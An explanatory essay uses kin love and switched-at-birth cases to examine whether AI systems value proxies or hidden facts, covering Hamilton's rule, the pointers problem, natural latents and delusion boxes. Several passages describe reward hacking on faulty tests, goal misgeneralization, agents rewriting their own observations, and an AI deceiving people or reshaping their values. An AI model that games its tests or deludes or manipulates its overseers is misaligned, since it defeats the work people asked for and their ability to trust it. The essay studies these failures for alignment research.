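# Kin love as a model for AI values about hidden facts rather than observations

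## Loving relatives one cannot identify directly

Kin love is the affection people feel for close relatives and their readiness to make sacrifices for them. Biologists trace it to genetic relatedness, which nobody can see, so people identify relatives by signs such as a childhood spent in the same home. But some people feel or act differently once they learn a fact about relatedness that those signs hadn't shown. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, face a similar gap between the scores they train a system on and the work they want from it. Kin love offers a model for asking whether the system's goals concern the score or the thing in the world that the score stood for.

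BBC's *Swapped at birth* describes a family that faced this question in 2022. Tony had grown up with a younger sister, Jessica. He sent a saliva sample to a DNA testing company, and the results listed a stranger, Claire, as his full sibling (both women's names are pseudonyms). The company matches users by how much DNA they share, which is typically about half for full siblings, according to The Nightly's *Switched at birth*. Tony thought the match was a mistake until he learned from Claire that she was born in the same hospital as Jessica, at about the same time. Someone had switched the two girls on a maternity ward in 1967.

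Claire visited five days after the results came. Tony greeted her in the driveway with "Hi Sis" and took her in to meet Joan, their mother. Joan and Claire have since become close and have gone on holiday together. Joan insists that Jessica is still her daughter and always will be, but she finds that their relationship has changed, and Jessica no longer calls her Mum.

If the family had loved Jessica as a genetic daughter and sister, they had been mistaken for 55 years, whereas if they had loved her as the girl who grew up in the house, the DNA result was irrelevant. Neither explanation covers everything they did. Joan did not stop loving Jessica, but within days she and Tony also welcomed a woman with whom they shared no memories, because they were biologically related to her.

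Suppose that developers train an AI system to write software and reward it whenever its code passes a set of automated tests. They chose the tests because code that passes them usually works. After long training, the system's code passes nearly every time. Someone then tells the system that one test contains an error, so correct code will fail it. The system may write the correct code or code that passes, and its training record doesn't show which it will do. The answer matters a good deal for alignment. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the researcher Paul Christiano sees the aim of alignment as a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it.

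### Hidden variables and their signs

Six terms describe both cases.

| Term | Meaning | In a family | In an AI that writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What an agent receives directly | The sight of one's mother nursing a baby | The text of the task and the test results |
| Hidden (latent) variable | A feature of the world that the agent must infer | Genetic relatedness | Whether the program does what its user needs |
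| Cue | An observable sign that usually goes with the hidden variable | A shared childhood home | A passed test |
| Target | What selection or training favoured, or what a designer intended | Help for genetic relatives | Working programs |
| Proxy | Something that went with the target and that an agent may pursue in its place | Closeness to whoever shared the home | A high count of passed tests |
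| Decoupling | A situation in which the cue or proxy and the target come apart | Two babies switched on a ward | A faulty test that correct code fails |

Even after the DNA test, Tony could not observe relatedness directly. He saw a name on a list of results, which was another cue, though a far better one than a shared home, and he had to infer the switch from it. Cues can also conflict. Jessica had fair hair in a dark-haired family, but Joan thought nothing of it, because some aunts and cousins had similar colouring and because this was the baby the hospital had given her.

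Whether a sign serves as a cue or a proxy depends on how the agent uses it. An engineer who treats passed tests as evidence of working code will stop relying on a test after learning that it is faulty, but one who has come to want the passes themselves has no reason to stop. It is also difficult to say what in the world, if anything, an agent's hidden variables correspond to, a difficulty alignment researchers call the pointers problem.

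### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, written r, is the probability that two individuals share a gene copy by recent common descent. It is about 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Any two people carry nearly identical DNA, but r measures only the extra sharing that comes from recent common ancestors.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton used this quantity to explain how self-sacrifice can evolve. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative may lose copies through the bearer and gain them through the relative, who has some chance of carrying the same gene. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced a measure that counts both routes and called it inclusive fitness. One starts with the number of offspring that an individual raises to adulthood, and takes away whatever part of that number is due to the help or harm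 of neighbours. One then adds the individual's own effects on each neighbour's reproduction, multiplied by r for that neighbour. Helpful behaviour raises inclusive fitness when

rb > c,

where b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both in units of reproduction. This is Hamilton's rule.

An act might lower the helper's fitness by one unit and raise the recipient's by three. If the recipient is a full sibling, the benefit weighted by relatedness is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for such acts spreads. If the recipient is a first cousin, the weighted benefit is 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene declines. Between two people in the position of Tony and Jessica, r is effectively zero, so no benefit, however large, would outweigh the helper's loss.

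Yet a gene cannot make help depend on r itself. As the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection* points out, our ancestors could not see another person's DNA and compare it with their own. At most, a gene could make help depend on something the senses can register, and selection then worked on the average result. Suppose nine in ten of the children a person grows up with are full siblings and the rest are unrelated. Their average r is 0.45, so the act just described yields 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. A gene for the rule "help the children you grew up with" spreads, although a tenth of the help goes to unrelated children.

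Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, also argued that selection should favour behaviour that depends on factors correlated with relationship. A rule as crude as being more generous near home than far from it might be enough. His evidence came largely from birds. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, at about the age when chicks begin to wander between nests. Noddies, terns that nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young, whereas sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn within four days. Parents in these species use a finer cue when a chick's presence in their nest would no longer reliably show that it is theirs. Hamilton also considered whether genes could cause an animal to perceive copies of those genes in others, and thought the idea less absurd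 than it sounds. But his mechanism required a perceptible feature, the ability to perceive it and a social response to it, so the animal would still be responding to a cue.

*The Psychology of Human Kin Recognition*, by Park, Schaller and Van Vugt, describes such mechanisms as if-then rules, for example "if I grew up with this individual, then she is kin". A rule can accept a stranger or miss a relative, and a change that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. Goslings sometimes take an unrelated animal as their parent because it was nearby at the right time, and some followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Warblers often treat any egg in their nest as their own, even one from another species. In humans, the best-studied cues are seeing one's mother care for a newborn and the number of years spent in the same household. Some psychologists think the mind combines these cues into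 an unconscious estimate of relatedness, called a kinship index.

None of this settles what kin love is about. Hamilton's general principle is that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to their relatedness, and "seem" leaves open what it actually values. The theory identifies the target of selection and predicts behaviour in the conditions where the behaviour evolved. As long as a warbler's nest holds only its own chicks, a warbler that feeds whatever is in the nest fits the prediction as well as a parent that cares about descent.

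### How reward changes a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages in training the language models behind AI assistants. During pre-training, the network learns to predict how documents continue. During post-training, developers adjust the numbers to make helpful and accurate responses more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely.

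Reinforcement learning makes such adjustments using a reward. The system attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a person, a program or a second network, scores the attempt. Training then shifts each number slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a circuit that makes a system more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. Nobody writes a goal into the network. Saying that it has a goal is a way of summarising how it chooses between actions, and the essay does not claim that any part of the network resembles a human motive.

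This is why success in training doesn't show which goal a system has learned. The essay considers a coding system whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model. Several different motivations could earn the maximum reward. The system might pursue the reward itself. It might want to be the version that developers deploy, to serve some unrelated long-term end, or it might have a set of narrower aims that together cover everything the graders check. If the graders make no errors, the motivation its developers hoped for, to write code that does what the user asked, does equally well. All of these motivations then lead to the same code and earn the same reward, so the training procedure can't use the reward to distinguish them.

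Training on examples without any reward raises the same problem. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and the model then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the same code no longer had this effect. The new requests made the code fit an obedient author rather than a malicious one. The character the model took on depended on which characters fitted the examples, and developers do not always notice every character that fits.

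*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025)

A study of game-playing agents separates two kinds of training situation. The true goal and the proxy call for the same behaviour in "non-distinguishing" levels but different behaviour in "distinguishing" levels. In one of its games, a mouse gathers keys to open chests. The mouse can reach at most three chests in the distinguishing levels, so a mouse that carries more than three keys has probably learned to value keys too much. Training never rewarded the proxy goals, yet agents that did badly at the true goal still had the skill to pursue the proxy.

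Alignment researchers distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, a system earns its score without achieving the intended task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this as doing well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true one. Leaving a faulty test in use during training encourages reward hacking, because a system that aims to pass the test then earns more than one that aims to write working code. In goal misgeneralization, the training signal was correct, but the system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Langosco and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2022. The case of the switched babies is closer to goal misgeneralization, because a shared home was a reliable sign of kinship for most of human history and hospital nurseries are new.

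### Four things an agent might value

An agent whose behaviour fitted the target throughout its past might value any of four things:

- The cue. A brother cares about whoever shared his childhood home, whatever their descent. A coding system works for the passed test.
- Its own belief. The brother wants to be sure that he has a sister, and a convincing forgery would satisfy him. The system works to reach the internal verdict that its code is good.
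- The fact. The brother cares whether this woman really is his sister, and the system whether the program really works.
- A particular individual. The brother loves Jessica, and no one else would do, not even someone with the same history and the same genes. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be attachment to one user or one project.

The easiest values to confuse are those about beliefs and those about facts. Tony welcomed Claire after his beliefs changed, but that does not show that he valued the belief, because every agent acts on what it believes. We can tell which one an agent values only when it can have one without the other, as when somebody offers it a comforting falsehood. Similarly, we can separate valuing a recorded score from valuing what it measures. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* describes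 students who want good grades but do not care what is written in the register. If the teacher records too low a mark by mistake, such a student still takes pride in work that has everything the teacher was looking for.

Evidence about kin love, or about a trained system, is useful here to the extent that it separates these four, and stories of switched babies partly do so. In a second case, from North Dakota, two men born on the same day in 1988 learned from DNA tests about 36 years later that they had gone home with the wrong parents. Evelyn Newton, who raised one of them, told Schuettler, Peipert and Johnson (2026), in *‘My mind was just completely blown’*, that he "is still my son" and that she feels robbed of the life she should have had with her biological son. The second remark is hard to explain if she valued only the cue or only the man she raised. Both women's accounts call for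 some caution, because Newton's family is suing the hospital for emotional distress and Joan's was still waiting for compensation when she spoke. Even complete candour would not show whether Joan's love for Jessica is attachment to Jessica herself or a lasting response to the cue of having raised her, because both would come from the same 55 years.

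## Formal models of values over hidden variables

A mathematical description of an agent has to state which variables its values depend on, so it can make the difference between caring about a fact and caring about its cue precise. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, does this with a simplified agent that stands in for a human being. The agent is Bayesian: it gives a probability to everything it is unsure of and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it observes something new. Its model of the world is a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. It also has a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible state of the network, with higher numbers for states it prefers. If X stands for all the variables together, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

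E[u(X) | do(A = a)].

E is an average over the possible states, each weighted by its probability. The "do" means the agent treats its action as set from outside the network, so it counts the action's effects but does not treat the action as evidence about earlier causes.

Most of the variables in such a network are hidden, because people's models of the world contain trees, cars and other people rather than patterns of light and sound. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Wentworth's main assumption is that human utility depends mostly on these hidden variables and hardly at all on what people observe directly.

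A parent's decision about a child, with invented numbers, shows how such an agent behaves. The hidden variable is whether the child is kin. The parent begins with a probability of 0.95 that it is. A cue, such as having cared for the child since birth, appears with probability 0.9 if the child is kin and 0.3 if not. Once the parent has observed the cue,

P(kin | cue) = (0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3) ≈ 0.983.

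Investing in the child takes 4 units and is worth 10 if the child is kin and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of kinship, the expected gain is 10p − 4, which is positive when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.983, the expected gain is about 5.83, so the parent invests.

A DNA test then comes back "unrelated". The test is wrong 0.1% of the time in each direction, so

P(kin | cue, "unrelated") = (0.9828 × 0.001) / (0.9828 × 0.001 + 0.0172 × 0.999) ≈ 0.054.

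Investing now has an expected value of about −3.46, so the parent stops. The cue is still present, but it was never a term in the parent's utility function.

### The state and the estimate

Both decisions depended on the parent's estimate p, as any agent's choices depend on its beliefs, but the utility function takes kinship itself as its input. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life. That hope may be satisfied or disappointed without anyone who holds it ever finding out. In a later review of the essay, Wentworth imagines paying to have one's name engraved on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a worker left the name off, the customer would lose something they cared about and never know.

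An agent can value such things without calculating how well the whole world is going. Suppose its utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each person's happiness. If a decision affects only one person, the agent needs to compare only that person's term under each option, because the other terms are the same whatever it does. A person can therefore value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think about.

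*The Pointers Problem* also describes what can go wrong when an AI system confuses a person's estimate of the state of the world with the state itself. The system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a mass killing in a distant country, but the pictures reveal it only if the news has covered it. The person ranks the worlds with coverage low and doesn't notice the killings in the others. The system could conclude that the person objects to news coverage of mass killings, and then favour worlds where the killings stay out of the news. This would raise the person's estimate of how good the world is while making the world worse by the person's own values.

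### What behaviour leaves open

It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of values an agent has. For any utility function over hidden variables, we can define a substitute that mentions only observations o and actions a:

u*(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(a)].

An agent that maximizes u* makes the same choices as the original agent. For the parent, u* assigns 5.83 to investing after the cue alone, −3.46 to investing after the cue and the "unrelated" result, and 0 to not investing. A parent with these numbers as basic values and no concept of kinship would invest and stop investing at the same moments. Behaviour also doesn't show how an agent values things it cannot influence, such as the happiness of those strangers.

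The list has a practical disadvantage. Suppose the parent learns that the laboratory was careless and that its tests are wrong 5% of the time. The same "unrelated" result now leaves the probability of kinship at 0.75, and investing has an expected gain of 3.5. The list needs a new entry for each error rate, whereas the parent who values kinship needs only the original payoffs and a model of how tests work. When an agent adjusts correctly to many unfamiliar kinds of evidence, the simpler explanation is that it values a hidden variable, which is a reason to prefer that explanation but not proof of it.

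### The pointers problem

A utility function over hidden variables is defined over variables in the agent's own model of the world, and that model may be wrong about what exists. Wentworth's example is a person who values the actual happiness of ghosts, not just the belief that they are happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that variable, so an AI system trying to help has nothing to improve.

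Ghosts are an extreme case of the pointers problem. Wentworth asks which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's model, if any do. The problem gets its name because the agent takes its hidden variables to point at real things, and they often do. "Tree", for example, picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

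An AI system that adopts a person's model of the world inherits its errors, but a better model may have no variable for what the person cares about. A mild version of this problem arises when a villager who has never heard of genes wants to know whether a child is "of my blood." Blood does not carry descent, but a geneticist could suggest something close to what the villager had in mind. Even here, more than one hidden variable could fit, and deciding which one kin love picks out requires a separate argument.

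A person who learns that ghosts do not exist may be unable to drop the subject, because their other values may depend on ghosts. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher from whose posts Wentworth took the name of the problem, imagines someone who justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by the need to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person would not know how to live and would not trust their own first reaction. An AI system that predicted that reaction perfectly and acted on it would be relying on a judgement that the person does not trust.

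Demski's other example is depression. People speak of it as one underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI system that modelled each symptom in detail might have no variable for depression, even though the people it served wanted to be rid of their depression. The system could go wrong by persuading them that their depression was gone, or by returning to the crude human model and treating them badly. Demski proposes judging the system's model from the person's point of view. A patient can reasonably believe that an outstanding psychiatrist tracks depression better than the patient does, and can want the psychiatrist's estimate to guide treatment. The patient wants that estimate to match the truth. Agreement with the patient's own estimate is a worse goal, because the psychiatrist could also achieve it by deceiving the patient.

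In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski also objects to combining a person's utility function with an AI system's beliefs. If the system believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person does not trust that belief, the system will make plans the person has reason to refuse, even with a perfect copy of the person's utility function. Demski concludes that an AI system should learn which beliefs people would endorse on reflection as well as what they value. Wentworth agrees that some cases need this kind of judgement, but expects a general method for matching variables between models to work in most cases and to return an error in the rest.

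Another objection is that an advanced AI system will understand English and so will know what people mean by "kin" or "happy". Wentworth replies that even if the right variable exists somewhere inside the system, developers still have to identify it, or refer to it in some other way, before they can train the system to act on it.

In a review that accompanies the essay, Vanessa Kosoy notes that the problem resembles what Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis, in which a single agent changes its basic picture of the world and has to work out what its old goals now mean. Kosoy thinks Wentworth's model leaves out the fact that people learn. Kosoy's version starts with a fixed, rough model whose states carry the rewards. Every more detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its states to states of the rough model. If r is the reward, a detailed state s is worth r(ι(s)).

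For the parent, the rough model might have two states, "kin" and "not kin". One hypothesis could describe inheritance through blood and another through DNA, each with its own rule for sorting its states into those two. When the parent switches from the blood hypothesis to the DNA one, the values carry over. The limitation is that the rough model itself never changes. If every state of a believer's rough model contained ghosts, the believer could not represent a world without them.

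### When two models share a hidden variable

Kosoy's maps answer the question for one agent that keeps its rough model. Two agents that learned about the world separately have no such model in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one of them can be sure that the other's hidden variables contain its own. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, with different models of the same environment, and make two assumptions:

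- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
- Each agent's hidden variable fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Once Alice knows the value of her variable, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂, and the same holds for Bob and his. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

Under these conditions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that its value can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each can be calculated from the other.

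The proof that redundancy is sufficient starts from Bob's model, where only his hidden variable connects X₁ and X₂. That variable must therefore carry whatever they have in common. Anyone can read the value of Alice's variable off either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that redundancy is also necessary by noting that Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable. This is allowed because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee must hold in this case too, so X₁ must determine her variable, and by the same reasoning X₂ must as well.

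The temperature of a gas is the standard example. Any moderately large portion of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one portion gives almost no information about the motion in a distant one. Such cases are approximate, and the theorem allows for this by measuring the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

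By the same measure, the parent starts with 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether the child is kin. Seeing whether the cue is present reduces this only to 0.22 bits on average, so kinship fails the redundancy condition if X₁ is the cue and X₂ a DNA test. But suppose X₁ and X₂ are DNA tests on two different sets of chromosomes, each with an error rate of 0.1%. Either test alone brings the uncertainty below 0.01 bits, and if their errors are independent, kinship is the only thing that links their results. Relatedness is then an approximate natural latent. If another agent predicted both tests equally well and had a variable that explained why they agreed, one could calculate from that variable who is kin to whom.

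People who know kin only through childhood cues have no such guarantee. An AI system could predict those cues just as accurately using a different variable, and so have no use for the concept of descent. The happiness of ghosts is an even harder case, because no two separate parts of the world each reveal it. The assumption of shared predictions may also fail when an AI system predicts much better than people do, though the two need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Finally, the theorem concerns only which concepts two agents share, so they may share the concept of kinship and value it quite differently.

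Redundancy is a strict condition, and Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser definition. When they introduced *Natural Latents* online, they called a previous paper mediocre because that definition had given much weaker guarantees. In a reader's example of the difference, a cold room may fog a mirror and give its occupant goose pimples. The temperature explains why the two occur together, but the exact temperature can't be inferred from either. A looser, "stochastic" natural latent can exist in such a case. The 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", announced a proof that a strict latent then exists too, at least approximately. In the cold room, the strict latent would be roughly whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror. A step in the proof turned out to be invalid, and the researchers published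 a new proof in August 2026. So two agents may share a coarse yes-or-no variable even when they can't determine the finer quantity behind it. *Condensation*, an essay on a theory by Sam Eisenstat, describes another approach to deciding when it makes sense to posit a hidden variable.

### Observations, beliefs and modelled states

A utility function can take several kinds of input: the agent's observations, its internal states, its actions, or states of the world outside it. Valuing a cue corresponds to a utility function over observations, valuing a belief to one over internal states, and valuing a fact or a particular individual to one over states of the world. For very simple devices, the choice is arbitrary. We can describe a thermostat as aiming at a temperature, a sensor reading or a switch position, and all three descriptions predict the same behaviour. The choice matters once an agent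 can interfere with its own observations.

Ring and Orseau, two AI theorists, studied this possibility with an imaginary device they called a delusion box. The box sits between an agent and its environment and lets the agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. An agent that maximizes a reward contained in its observations can use the box to show itself the highest reward at every step. Ring and Orseau argued that such an agent will use the box once it is confident that the box exists. They concluded the same about agents that pursue a goal defined by observations and agents that try to predict their next observation.

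Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, offers people as a counterexample. He cannot see his dogs as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are content. When he watches a film that evening, he will see false scenes, but he will treat them as make-believe and will not change his beliefs about the dogs. He would avoid a delusion that left him unable to tell how they were.

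Hibbard builds this into an agent in two steps. The agent first infers, from its history h of observations and actions, the most probable model of its environment. It then computes utility from the states z of that model, weighting each by its probability:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, model) × u(h, z).

In Hibbard's first example, three hidden switches change in a regular pattern with a 1% chance of an error at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but Hibbard proves that it will not, because its model predicts that blinding itself would make its guesses worse, and a guess made with 50% confidence earns half a point on average. In a second example, where the agent must predict a variable that it can see, it averages 0.875 points per step if it observes honestly and 0.5 if it deludes itself.

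The agent in these examples protects its observations because it needs them. Hibbard notes that this motive disappears if the environment is perfectly predictable, since an agent that has learned how the environment works no longer gains from observing it. The argument rests on two examples, not a general theorem. It also faces the pointers problem. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the designer has to describe the thing to be valued and hope that some part of the finished model matches the description. Hibbard's illustration is a utility function that gives 1 when "John Smith" is healthy and 0 otherwise. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard specifies the utility function directly, and whether training by reward could produce one like it is a separate question.

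An agent might also change itself to value delusion. Hibbard proves that an agent will not rewrite its utility function if it judges the change by its current utility function, changes itself only for a strict improvement, and lives in an environment that cannot read or alter its program. An agent that cares about a fact similarly uses its current beliefs to judge a pill that would change them, while an agent that cares about its own beliefs judges the pill by what it would believe afterwards. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) also warns that an AI system might change the people whose values it serves so that they are easier to satisfy. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes evaluating outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another.

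The list-like substitute u* reproduces the behavior of even Hibbard's agent, because its inputs include actions. It can give a low value to cases where the reward is high and the agent has switched on the box. Offering an agent false observations can therefore expose one that cares only about what it observes, but cannot rule out an agent with a sufficiently long list.

### Three tests

The parent's decision can now separate the four kinds of value. Four parents all pay 4 to invest, and differ in what makes the investment worth 10:

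- The cue-valuer gains 10 if the cue is present.
- The belief-valuer gains 10 times its final confidence that the child is kin.
- The fact-valuer gains 10 if the child is kin.
- The individual-valuer gains 10 if the investment goes to this particular child.

While the cue is present and nobody has tested the child, all four invest.

In the disclosure test, we tell an agent that the cue and the fact differ and see whether its behaviour changes. When the DNA result comes back "unrelated", the fact-valuer stops investing because the expected value of doing so is now −3.46. The cue-valuer and the individual-valuer continue. But the belief-valuer also stops, since its confidence has fallen to 0.054 and its payoff from investing is the same −3.46.

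If an agent's payoff rises in proportion to its confidence, no sequence of truthful disclosures can show whether it values the fact or the belief. Before any test, the fact-valuer expects 5.83 from investing. With a perfect test it could invest only if the child were kin, for an expected 0.983 × 6 ≈ 5.90, so it would give up to about 0.07 for the test. The belief-valuer would give up the same amount, because after a perfect test its confidence will be 1 with probability 0.983 and 0 otherwise, which yields the same expected payoff. The match is exact for any honest evidence, because a Bayesian agent's current confidence equals its expected confidence after seeing the evidence.

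In the counterfeit test, someone offers the agent a false cue or belief. Suppose the parents can take a pill that makes them certain the child is kin. Before the DNA test, the belief-valuer would give up to about 0.17 units of payoff for the pill, because certainty would raise its payoff from 5.83 to 6. The fact-valuer would give up nothing, because it already intends to invest and the pill does not change the child's descent.

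The difference is much larger after the "unrelated" result. The belief-valuer will not invest, so it now expects 0, and the pill would give it 6. The fact-valuer can foresee that the pill would make it invest in a child who is probably not kin, so it would give up as much as 3.46 to avoid the pill. An experimenter would therefore learn more by disclosing the result before offering the pill. The cue-valuer has no interest in the pill, but if the cue were missing, it would give up as much as 6 for a forged one.

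The substitution test replaces the child with another who fits the same cues or description. The individual-valuer objects to the swap. The cue-valuer does not mind it if the new child displays the same cue, and the belief-valuer and the fact-valuer do not mind it if they think the new child is equally likely to be kin.

| What the parent values | After an "unrelated" result | Would then pay for the pill | Objects to an equivalent child |
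|---|---|---|---|
| The cue | Keeps investing | Nothing | No |
| Its own belief | Stops | Up to 6 | No |
| The fact | Stops | Up to 3.46 to avoid it | No |
| This individual | Keeps investing | Nothing | Yes |

For the system that writes code, a disclosure would be telling it that a test is faulty. A counterfeit would be a switch that marks every test as passed, and a substitution would be moving the system from one user's project to another of the same kind.

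Real agents will not fit the table as neatly, because a fact-valuer who distrusts the laboratory can look like a cue-valuer. If the parent thinks the DNA test is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, an "unrelated" result leaves the probability of kinship above 0.4, and the parent rightly keeps investing. So before concluding that an agent ignores the fact, an experimenter needs to know whether it believed the disclosure.

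A belief-valuer may also be more sensitive to losing confidence than the example assumed. Suppose its payoff is 10 times the square root of its confidence. At a confidence of 0.983, it expects about 5.91 from investing without a test, slightly more than the 5.90 it would expect after a perfect test, so it would refuse the test even if it were free. The fact-valuer in this model never has a reason to refuse free and honest evidence, because at worst it can ignore the result. Avoiding a DNA test can therefore be a sign of valuing the belief, if the result would have no other bad effects, such as a family quarrel.

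Finally, an agent may value more than one of the four. Suppose a parent gains 5 if the child is kin and another 5 because it is this child. The expected gain from investing is 5.91 before the DNA test and 1.27 after the "unrelated" result. The parent still invests, so an observer who recorded only that decision would conclude that kinship had never mattered. An observer who measured how much the parent was willing to give up would have seen most of the gain disappear. Joan, whose relationship with Jessica changed but did not end, may be such a parent.

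## Arguments about what kin love refers to

Tony called Claire "Sis" the first time they met. Several different things could have made the word fit, and unlike the happiness of ghosts, all of them exist. The difficulty is choosing between them. Someone who loves a sibling or a child might love any of these:

- The cue pattern: whoever fits the cues, such as a shared childhood home.
- Shared DNA: whoever carries enough of the same genetic sequence.
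- Descent: whoever comes from the same parents, whatever medium carries the inheritance.
- The social role: whoever the family, the law and custom treat as a sibling or a child.
- This particular person, whoever their parents turn out to be.

The disclosure, counterfeit and substitution tests give a different pattern of results for most of them.

| If love refers to | On learning "you are not related" | Would accept a forged sign of kinship | Minds an equivalent replacement |
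|---|---|---|---|
| The cue pattern | It does not change | Yes | No |
| Shared DNA | It weakens | No | No, if the DNA matches as well |
| Descent | It weakens | No | No, if the parents are the same |
| The social role | It does not change while the role lasts | Not usually | No, if the newcomer takes over the role |
| This particular person | It does not change | No | Yes |

Someone might also value only the belief that one of these holds.

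Shared DNA and descent nearly always go together, but there are exceptions. If a woman has an identical twin, her twin's daughter shares about as much DNA with her as her own daughter does. If her love referred only to shared DNA, she would have equal reason to love both girls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a more extreme example, Swampman, an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance when particles collide. A chance copy of Claire would match Tony's DNA as closely as Claire does, but it would have no parents, so it could not be his sister by descent.

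The counterfeit test gives an unclear result for social roles, because people partly create a role by believing in it. Suppose a couple raise a boy as their adopted son, and the adoption certificate is a forgery. After his parents, teachers and neighbours have treated him as a son for thirty years, it would be odd to say he never was one.

Attachment to a particular person does not depend on what the person is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both women, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Joan's love could likewise be for Jessica because Jessica was the baby she brought home, even if another baby would have prompted identical feelings.

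Claire was a stranger to Tony when he welcomed her, so neither childhood cues nor attachment to her can easily explain the welcome. A social role might explain it, because custom gives a long-lost biological sister a place in the family. If it doesn't, the welcome fits shared DNA and descent equally well, and a case of switched babies cannot distinguish between them.

### Children who move to silicon

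Most parents care very much about their children, but in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) asks whether they fundamentally care that the children have genomes. He imagines that the children are going to move to silicon, and asks whether their parents would protest that this destroyed almost all the value at stake. Soares thinks they would probably go on loving their children, and concludes that this love is separate from genetic fitness.

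The case belongs to a wider argument that people do not maximize inclusive fitness. In another thought experiment, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful sights with a module that does the same job by calculation, such as leading them to safe places with plenty of food. The offer also makes up for any loss of appeal to potential partners. In a harsher offer, the person would be killed and their atoms used to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximizer would accept both offers, and Soares would refuse both. He takes this as a warning about AI, because concepts that agree in ordinary conditions tend to diverge in extreme ones. An AI system that valued human good only in the way people value fitness might therefore create a future with little good in it.

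Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that the target in the silicon case is ambiguous. In the ancestral past, descent always ran through DNA, so selection could not have favoured people who valued genomes over people who valued any pattern that parents pass to their children. Turner calls this an identifiability problem, meaning that the evolutionary record does not determine which target is the right one. It fits both "fitness for genomes only" and "fitness for all the relevant information patterns", whether in nucleotides or in binary code. If the target was the wider one, parents who love their silicon children have not missed it.

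Turner also doubts the claim about extremes. Soares's reasoning implies that Turner and a copy who differed only in valuing coffee at $40 a month would become seriously misaligned once either gained the power to pursue its goals hard. Turner finds this implausible.

Soares had already granted part of the point about ambiguity. Natural selection can't want anything, so it makes no sense to ask whether it "wanted" descendants or copies of genomes. But this doesn't reassure Soares, because an AI system could likewise decide that people's wishes are too incoherent to count as clear goals. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, even the premise that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness is shorthand and technically incorrect. If so, evolution had no single target that kin love could have missed.

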